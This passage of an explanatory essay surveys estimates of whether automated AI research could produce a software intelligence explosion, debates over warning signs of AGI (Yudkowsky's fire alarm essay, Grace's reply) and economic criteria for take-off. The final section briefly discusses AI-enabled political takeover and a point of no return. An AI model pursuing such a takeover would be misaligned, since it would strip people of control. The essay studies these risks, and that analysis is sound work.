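| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 9 months | 10 months | 13-fold |

The last column matters because software can't improve forever. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. At an r of 1.1, a tenfold acceleration uses up ten of those orders of magnitude. At 1.05 it would need 20, more than the top of Forethought's range. So if r is barely above 1, the mathematical condition for an explosion is met, but software might reach its limits before progress speeds up dramatically.

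r also doesn't determine the speed by itself, because ε equals β × (r − 1). Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, whereas a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is really 1 and r is still 1.39, β has to be 0.72. Progress then takes 23 months to become ten times as fast instead of 17. That is a small change compared with the effect of lowering r to 1.1.

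### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from years in which people did the work. Over those years software improved at a fairly steady percentage rate. According to the equation, this happens when growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, or when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of quality. Rearranging gives:

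r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take a simple case. Algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and research effort also triples, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. But they list several other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and they cite growth in staff of between two- and threefold a year. The choice among these figures changes the answer completely:

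| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort triples each year | r if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training of small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold (pre-training, an earlier estimate) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a later estimate) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

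Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

More careful studies also disagree. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) gives central estimates of 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09), and a range of 0.38 to 2.71 for a third field. Chan and colleagues averaged the three to get their λ and β. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 4. Forethought's central value is 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), and Ege Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 from computer chess. These estimates come from a small set of fields, none of which is AI research as a whole.

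Research effort is hard to measure even within one field. Ho and Whitfill measured it by counting the people who had published papers in the field. The estimate of r will be wrong if this count leaves out a neighbouring field that contributed ideas and grew at a different rate. The count is also a poor measure of research effort at companies that no longer publish their best work.

A more serious problem is that computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers. If much of the progress required larger computers, the estimates of r include gains that researchers could not have made on fixed hardware. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, improves efficiency greatly in large training runs but much less in small ones. Chan and colleagues think the estimates are therefore too high when applied to an explosion driven by software alone.

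The estimates also measure efficiency by the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computation needed to run the model. Nobody knows how similar r is for these two kinds of efficiency.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better ways for a model to use tools. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one, gains in ability matter more than the equation implies.

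These errors don't obviously cancel, and more historical data of the same kind wouldn't remove them. Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and they want companies to run experiments. Even a good estimate of past returns would have to be extrapolated a long way, because economists have mostly tested the equation on industries that grow by a few per cent a year.

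### Whether research labour can replace computing power

The calculation so far assumes that more AI researchers mean proportionally more research, even though they would all share the same computers for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

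Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If research labour L and computing power C have equal weight, useful research effort is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour can replace computing power without limit if ρ is positive, but if ρ is negative, the scarcer input eventually limits how fast research can go. With ρ = −0.2, a thousand times as much labour makes research about ten times as fast, and infinitely many perfect researchers would make it 2⁵, or 32, times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 for the same ρ. The limit falls to 4 times with ρ = −0.5 and to 2 times with ρ = −1.

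Nobody knows ρ well enough to choose between these. Epoch AI argued that if ρ is negative, a software-driven acceleration could last only until computing power ran short, but it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

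One argument against a strongly negative ρ is that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. This is good evidence against the simple formula, but not against a version in which progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because the computing power needed for each of those experiments has also grown enormously.

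The dispute is therefore about how large experiments have to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models and predict the results for large ones, better software reduces the computing power each test needs, so the same computers can run more tests. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the savings don't help, because researchers also use the same improvements to attempt more ambitious runs. Chan and colleagues say the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion in the second case. Researchers already make useful predictions from very small models, but that doesn't show the method will keep working as the largest models grow.

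Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which a better algorithm gives no benefit until a company has enough computing power to exploit it. If computing power stayed fixed, AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms while the models stopped improving. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because the companies were adding computing power and looking for such algorithms. Researchers who expected computing power to stay fixed might look for different ones.

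A company could settle much of this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes. The company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but companies have published so little that even guesses would help.

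Training data could run short as well as computing power. On current trends, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can produce their own training data, because a computer can check the answers. AI research also has many problems that a computer can check, though biology has fewer.

### The loop before full automation

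The discussion so far concerns what happens after AI has taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning AI progress would speed up even if a company added no staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

Their condition is closely related to r. Let p be the percentage by which useful research effort rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Then:

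strength of the loop = r × p

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the loop's strength is above 1. Chan and colleagues assume that p is 1 under full automation, so the strength then depends only on r. Today p should be smaller, because people still do much of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate p using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points to that score. With their r of 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

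They then compare this with the progress between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. To meet the condition, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive, so the loop is not yet strong enough.

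The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers engineering, not research as a whole. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. If the same calculation uses those figures, the loop is weaker still:

| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop if r is 1 | How much stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 7 times |
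| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |

In September 2026 Naam published his own estimate in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He thought the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His figure sounds far more sceptical than that of Cunningham and colleagues, and the table shows that a lower estimate of how much AI helps is enough to explain most of the difference.

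Naam also stressed how much help AI still needs. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models completed only 86% without human intervention. Their time horizon on research tasks at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes, compared with roughly four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks, an estimate extrapolated from its ECI score. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely alone. These numbers are good evidence that full automation was not close at either company, but weaker evidence about how strong the loop is now, because an AI that needs a person's help every 15 minutes can still make that person much more productive.

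The result that the loop is too weak also depends on r. If algorithms are improving tenfold a year, as the highest estimate has it, r is about 2.1 instead of 1. The strength is then 1.2 with the fourfold gain in productivity, which would mean that the loop already sustains itself. With a twofold gain it is 0.6. So the answer for 2026 depends on two quantities that AI companies could measure and mostly haven't published. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data at all on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. (OpenAI did report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but not what the share was.)

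The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Later models probably add more per point than earlier ones, since a model that can run an experiment helps a researcher more than one that completes lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop strength below 1. In that case, the faster pace would fade if the company stopped adding computing power and staff.

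The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would cost half as much as before, and the acceleration would end there. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely because they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

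*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption of full automation and models AI as taking over a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. An explosion then requires AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it can do and to learn new tasks quickly enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, and if it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more of them.

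Each requirement has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its yearly growth rate (0.92) by the growth rate of research staff (0.86), both in logarithms, and gets 1.07. The estimate for new tasks uses METR's time horizons and how long people take to do the tasks in METR's test. If research tasks vary in length as METR's do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives an r of 3.45, far above the threshold.

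Tadepalli then varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which is one reason this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Measuring the growth rate of efficiency would help most, because it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of runs where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

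Tadepalli's result weakens the common argument that a few tasks that are hard to automate would prevent an explosion, provided METR's tasks resemble AI research. Naam's figures from OpenAI are a reason to doubt that they do, but the 3.45 leaves a lot of room for error. If r for efficiency is below 1, however, automating tasks faster won't help.

These researchers disagree less than they seem to, because some of their estimates are for partial automation and others are for full automation. Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 is for a future in which AI does all the research, while the loop strength of 0.56 is for 2026. Chan and colleagues accept, citing Cunningham and colleagues, that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold.

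Naam expects AI to do research on its own eventually, but he thinks diminishing returns would still prevent a runaway explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough. That implies r would be 1 or less even after full automation, whereas Chan and colleagues estimate that it is above 1. Only better measurements of efficiency, research effort and the need for experiments could show who is right.

### How long one round of the loop takes

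The equation may also have the wrong form, which better measurements would not fix. It assumes that each improvement immediately makes AI researchers more productive. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord (2026) calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, and shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it changes the kind of growth that is possible.

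(Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β. When β is close to 1 the two are nearly equal, but they are different quantities.)

Software quality can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit in before that date. If every round takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and their finite improvements add up to a finite total even if each is larger than the last. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if each round adds the square of the current quality, quality grows as an exponential of an exponential when rounds have a fixed length, while the continuous version of the equation reaches infinity in finite time.

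The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If the rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds cannot fit into a finite time. If they take 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on, they all fit into two years, and even a fixed improvement per round then takes quality to infinity. The length of the rounds thus matters more than the size of the improvements, though one might expect the opposite from the smooth equation.

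This affects the figures from Chan and colleagues well before the 19-month limit. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, but in their calculation the third doubling of software quality already takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. Suppose that a company upgrades its AI researchers only once every three months, and that everything else in the calculation stays the same:

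| Months after full automation | Improvement with instant upgrades | Improvement with upgrades every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 12 | 13-fold | 5-fold |
| 18 | 1,900-fold | 18-fold |
| 24 | No answer (infinite after 19 months) | 110-fold |

If software had kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would have improved 16-fold after 18 months, almost as much as with the three-month upgrades. By 24 months it would have improved 40-fold, so the loop makes a real difference by then, but a much smaller and later one than in the original calculation.

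Companies might avoid some of this delay by improving a model after pre-training instead of starting again, or by making training more efficient so that runs are shorter. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how far either could go. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software it uses to access its tools, but he expects the gains from these rounds to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

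Ord therefore considers it plausible that the acceleration would be temporary. Progress would speed up while AI shortened each round from the pace of human research to that of machines, and AI could improve enormously during this phase. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and it would eventually level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

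This makes the early data hard to interpret. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, it would appear under the smooth equation to be on course to reach infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that growth never does this if its rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the later stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers.

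## The fire alarm argument: whether people would agree in time

Better data on self-improvement would help only if people agreed on what the data meant and were willing to act on it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they probably wouldn't agree until it was too late. He was answering people who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety work and proposed to start when it came closer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the essay, quotes his prediction in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that people who wait won't, in the average case, act until "after it's essentially over".

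He answered partly with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that doesn't involve alarms. If astronomers spotted a spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing right away. The rest of the essay is about why no later event would make it clear to everyone that it was time to start.

### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came in through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within four minutes. According to a textbook hosted by CNM, a college in New Mexico, only one of the eight three-person groups (12%) reported it in that time. Two more groups reported it later, and the other five never did. When the psychologists put a student with two actors who ignored the smoke, the student reported it only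 10% of the time.

The effect is larger than it looks, because it takes only one person in a group to report the smoke. If each of three students had a 75% chance of reporting it regardless of the others, someone would do so in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look frightened, so people try to appear calm while they watch how others react, and they take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. People leave more readily for an alarm than for smoke coming from under a door, even though most alarms are false and the smoke is better evidence of fire.

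When Yudkowsky said that AGI has no fire alarm, he meant that people would always be able to argue about the warning signs, and that no AI result would make it socially safe for everyone to act on them.

The experiment's numbers look like stronger evidence for this than they are. Katja Grace (2021), who led the surveys of AI researchers and wrote a long reply to the essay, points out that the students who stayed put said they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They didn't say they were embarrassed, and they claimed to have paid little attention to the others. They may have been hiding their fear even from themselves, but the others' calm may instead have persuaded them, correctly, that there was no fire.

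The presence of other people may also matter less when the danger is obvious. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which it did not discourage people from stepping in during violent or dangerous emergencies, and could even encourage them. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* describes the effect only as weaker in situations that people perceive as dangerous. Street violence isn't much like AI progress, but these findings suggest that people hold back mainly while a threat is ambiguous. That is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because he expected the threat from AI to stay ambiguous until the end.

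### Why no AI result would settle the matter

Yudkowsky's main reason is a selection effect. People don't know in advance how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive tasks that AI completes tend to be those whose difficulty they had most overestimated. Some people thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that a computer can play chess without it. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at Go, was better evidence of progress because it relied on fairly general methods. But anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easy too. Settling the argument would require watching a thousand Earths and counting how often AGI followed within ten years of a Go victory.

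Yudkowsky also thought that most experts are badly placed to see AGI coming. Its arrival depends on what the most knowledgeable people can do, while everyone else judges by what they could do themselves. Even at the frontier, work always feels hard, because companies pay researchers to do what is difficult at the time. He asked on Twitter how old a result in neural networks had to be before one computer science graduate could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. Researchers who expect slow progress because their daily work is hard are judging by how hard it is with current tools.

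Yudkowsky suspected that many confident forecasts weren't based on any model. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then 50–60%, and a paper soon reported about 70%, which Yudkowsky acknowledged didn't refute the forecast. He argued that people who hesitate to make predictions about the next two years can't know much about the next ten or more.

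One reader of the essay pointed out that a forecast can stay the same until the last moment without being a mistake. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If AGI needed a single insight with a 5% chance of arriving each year, the best forecast would stay at 20 years until the insight arrived.

If AGI instead needed three such insights, one after another, the expected wait would start at 60 years and fall to 40 and then 20 as researchers found them. People could see AGI getting closer if they knew how many insights remained. Yudkowsky thought they wouldn't know, and that after each breakthrough they would be about as uncertain as before.

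### Flight and nuclear energy

Yudkowsky also argued from history that a technology often still seems decades away a few years before it appears, even to the people about to build it. His examples are good, but the history behind each is more complicated.

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. The source for the remark is a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in 1908, when he was famous and the mistake made a good story. It is believable, because their glider had produced much less lift in the summer of 1901 than they had calculated. But they became less pessimistic before the flight. They built a wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901, had a glider they could control by the end of 1902, and then turned to the engine. For the last year or so, they had good reason to think they were close, though very few other people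 did.

Ernest Rutherford said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, which did take far more energy than it released. Yudkowsky describes him as dismissing energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was still wrong to judge the future by the tools of 1933, so the example supports Yudkowsky's point about tools. But the physicist Leo Szilard, who had the same knowledge to work from, read about the speech in a newspaper, thought of a nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, and applied for a patent on it in 1934.

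The third example is Enrico Fermi, who ran the first chain reaction in December 1942. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible with uranium. The figure seems to come from a conversation that Szilard later recounted. As Szilard recalled it, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi was soon running experiments to test the idea. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had later put nuclear power fifty years away, but said he had lost the citation.

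In August 1939, more than three years before Fermi's reactor worked, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction might soon be possible. The government set up a committee that autumn, though it moved slowly at first. A few people had enough evidence to act, and persuaded a government to begin, well before physicists agreed. The public heard about nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima, mostly because governments had kept the work secret.

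Yudkowsky's choice of examples is a problem too. To judge how much we can learn from an expert's forecast of "fifty years", we need to know how often experts make it when a technology is near and how often they make it when it is far away. If the rates are the same, the forecast is no evidence about the date, which is roughly what Yudkowsky believed. But all his examples are of technologies that were near, and he picked them because the forecasts turned out wrong. They show that leading researchers can misjudge a technology a few years before it works, but not how often they do.

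### Grace's reply

Grace agreed with about half of the essay but thought that fire alarms were a poor model of how people respond to danger, including fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing, and people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room anyway. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left quickly once a person in a fire warden's vest appeared. When a Woolworths shop in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. (The alarm may also have come too late for them.)

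If fire alarms often fail to get people out, they can't create much common knowledge that it is time to leave. Grace thought they work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and carry the authority of a school or fire brigade that will be angry with anyone who stays. They also give a nervous person something to point to other than a feeling. Alarms can do all this without convincing everyone at once. Likewise, someone worried about AI can point to a striking new model, or to a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and one listener may take the worry more seriously.

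She thought concern usually spreads through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another says yes, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried as it learns more. The first person to leave risks looking foolish, but makes leaving easier for the second. Several risks became widely recognised without a single decisive moment. For example, the US National Academy of Sciences looked into whether certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer because a smaller group of scientists was already worried. Its 1976 report supported the theory, and national bans followed.

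People can have unmistakable evidence of a danger and still not know what to do about it. The bombing of Hiroshima came closest to showing the whole world a danger at once, but Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

Yudkowsky and Grace therefore also give different advice. Yudkowsky thought people should act now because they would never feel more certain than they already did. Grace thought they should keep following the evidence, correct for the pressure to look relaxed, and not rush into AI safety work just because no alarm is coming.

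Grace's account explains how agreement can grow without an alarm, but it doesn't show that people will agree soon enough. The ozone layer deteriorated over years, while in some models of a take-off people would have months to respond. In a footnote Grace admits that she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that the coordinated response will come too late. Her view on timing is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than the rest of her reply suggests.

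### What happened after 2017

Yudkowsky expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end. Gloor (2024), in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, thought Yudkowsky had been wrong in at least one important respect, because ChatGPT gave people who hadn't been following AI a direct sense of where it was heading and made it much easier to ask governments for serious policies. Many experts changed their minds. But Gloor thought Yudkowsky was still right that there was no clear consensus, even on whether to take short timelines seriously.

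Metaculus's median date for AGI also moved almost four decades earlier between 2020 and early 2026, so it is hard to argue that the state of uncertainty stayed the same. Yudkowsky had allowed that people might one day be able to say that timelines were getting shorter, but he didn't expect them to learn from this how much time was left. Forecasts made in 2026 support him, since they range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond.

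Yudkowsky had also listed what leading scientists said it would take to convince them. One item was an AI that seemed smart in conversation, which he treated as equivalent to AGI itself. A later reader of the essay asked whether ChatGPT, which did seem smart in conversation, was therefore AGI. Most people thought it was not, and the argument continued even though an AI had passed one of the proposed tests. The selection effect predicts this, although Yudkowsky was subject to it too.

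*AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* proposes a test that is easier to check. It defines an alarm as anything that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, author of a well-known book on AI alignment, did at the time. This standard is lower than Yudkowsky's because researchers need only sound worried, not agree on a date or a response. The post gives a 25% chance of neither an alarm nor an interesting story about what prevented one, but describes its probabilities as guesses. Nothing had clearly met the standard by late 2026.

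### Declaring a take-off while it happens

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the take-off had started. If a take-off begins when AI has roughly human-level research ability, he was too early, because no AI could do a researcher's whole job at the time. But Altman was describing a gradual process that people would get used to. On that definition the claim is hard to refute, and therefore not very informative.

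Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also spoke about it in October. By then, prominent people at three of the leading companies had raised the subject in public.

In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported. Naam accepted that AI was helping with research but thought the loop was far too weak to sustain itself.

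These positions conflict less than they appear to. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean that AI helps to build better AI, which was plainly true by 2026, or that the loop sustains itself, which Cunningham and colleagues had found was not yet happening. AI could also be speeding up research before it is AGI, so Marcus and Amodei could both be right. Agreeing on definitions would settle some of the dispute, but people would still disagree about what happens next.

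Yudkowsky's argument about knowledge at the frontier implies that the people best placed to see the start of a take-off work at the leading companies. They also profit when investors and customers believe that their AI is improving quickly, so a sceptic can always explain a company's announcement as marketing. That explanation fits Amodei's essay less well, since he was arguing for slower development, but a sceptic could still give it.

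Grace had suggested that a statement by someone like Stephen Hawking is more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because he takes responsibility for the judgement and other people can rely on it. Something similar happened in November 2026, when METR's outside estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic led forecasters to change their dates. The estimate persuaded one group of specialists but did not bring everyone else to agree, which is closer to Grace's account than to Yudkowsky's.

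Yudkowsky expected that shortly before AGI the heads of major AI groups would still be publishing articles against worrying about human extinction. That expectation has held up poorly. By the end of 2026 Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, and Christiano, on OpenAI's board, wanted a pause in some research. Both could say so without obvious embarrassment. But Yudkowsky was right that other people would still be protesting even when it became respectable to say that AGI was near.

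The public may find it harder than specialists do to see that AI progress is speeding up. *Warning shots*, a forum post from 2026, compares recent progress to racing cars. From the side of the track, a car at 150 miles an hour and one at 400 are both a blur. If every new model brings large improvements, people who read only headlines may think progress is steady when it has sped up.

### Hindsight

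Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them an outcome and asked everyone to judge how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who had heard an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when it was false. The outcome they heard also affected which facts in the account they thought had mattered.

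Yudkowsky was worried about that last effect. Someone reading a history of flight knows which experiments led to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, but a newspaper reader in 1902 had to pick them out from many others that led nowhere. If superintelligence arrives by 2028, Altman's 2025 statement will look perceptive, and Marcus will look like the people who still denied that heavier-than-air flight was possible after the Wrights had flown. If progress stalls, Altman will look like a salesman, even though what both men knew when they spoke is the same in either case.

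So a take-off that seems obvious afterwards may not have been obvious at the time, because hindsight can exaggerate how visible the signs were. But it is also a mistake to excuse every missed sign as hindsight. Gloor asked whether he should have foreseen the reaction to ChatGPT. He thought this was too much to expect before GPT-2, but that the reaction became at least a clear possibility somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He thought he had missed it because he forecast what AI would be able to do without asking how people would respond. It should have struck him as odd, he thought, to imagine a world with something like ChatGPT in which nobody new became concerned.

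Writing down probabilities in advance is the best protection against hindsight bias. Lifland and colleagues could tell how much METR's estimate had surprised them because their August model had given such a speed-up a very low probability. Without that record, they might have wrongly remembered expecting it.

### Acting without agreement

Yudkowsky gives good reasons to doubt that a single AI result will make everyone agree, and the years since 2017 mostly support him. His argument doesn't imply that evidence will be missing or weak. He took seriously the possibility of a secret project with few outside signs, but the rest of his argument concerns signs that people can see and dispute.

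How much the lack of agreement matters depends on who has to act. A researcher can change jobs because of a 30% chance of a take-off, and a company's board can stop a training run even if its competitors disagree. But an international limit on AI development requires governments that distrust each other to accept the same evidence, or at least the same rule.

Grace thought people could build such a rule in advance, just as they build fire alarms. Researchers would choose something measurable, persuade a respected authority that it matters, and agree on what to do when it reaches a certain level. People find it easier to be cautious about a distant emergency, because planning for one doesn't make them look frightened. Yudkowsky doubted that institutions which had ignored the problem for years would respond competently to one more warning. Gloor noted that companies already test their models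 for dangerous abilities, but that an alarming result at one laboratory won't slow the industry unless it triggers a rule that applies to every company.

With a rule of this kind, people don't have to agree on what a result means after it arrives. The rule still needs a quantity that changes measurably while there is time to act, and we can't learn from the smoke experiment or the history of flight whether a take-off would produce one.

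## Economic statistics: the Industrial Revolution, recessions and output growth

Economic output is an obvious candidate for a rule of this kind. Governments publish it on a fixed schedule, and people who disagree about AI use the same figures. A take-off should eventually make output grow much faster, but this may happen too late for people to respond.

### Christiano's criterion

Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow take-off, which the research group AI Impacts quotes, requires world output to double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling. The annual growth rate that doubles output in n years is 2^(1/n) − 1:

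| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano also expected output to double over eight years before it doubled over two. He reasoned that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of AGI would still have almost as big an impact. He expected companies to have AI that could raise annual growth to perhaps 50% first, and AI that could double output in a year probably years later.

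The four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling starts, because any year in which output doubles is also the end of a four-year period in which it at least doubled. Suppose growth is 3% and then doubles every year, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. The first four-year doubling ends late in the year of 48% growth, three or four months before the first one-year doubling begins, so this take-off just counts as slow. If growth triples every year instead, to 9%, 27%, 81% and 243%, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling is complete, and the take-off is fast.

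In the first unusual year, output grows by 6% in one case and 9% in the other, and an ordinary boom could explain either. By the time economists could confirm the slow case, output would be growing by nearly 50% a year. The criterion can therefore classify a take-off afterwards, but it gives poor warning of one.

### Whether output would rise first

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that economic growth might not speed up until after the events that matter most. He cared about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but after different delays and perhaps through different AI capabilities.

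To speed up the whole economy, companies would have to design products, build factories and make AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. A political takeover might need only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would hardly affect output. Kokotajlo accepted that rapid growth could come before a takeover, but argued that the two are only loosely connected, so the growth rate is a poor guide to how much time is left.

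He gave European colonialism as an example. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was already hard to see who could reverse this. But world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

A commenter replied that Kokotajlo was looking at the wrong region. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, both very fast by earlier standards. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output.

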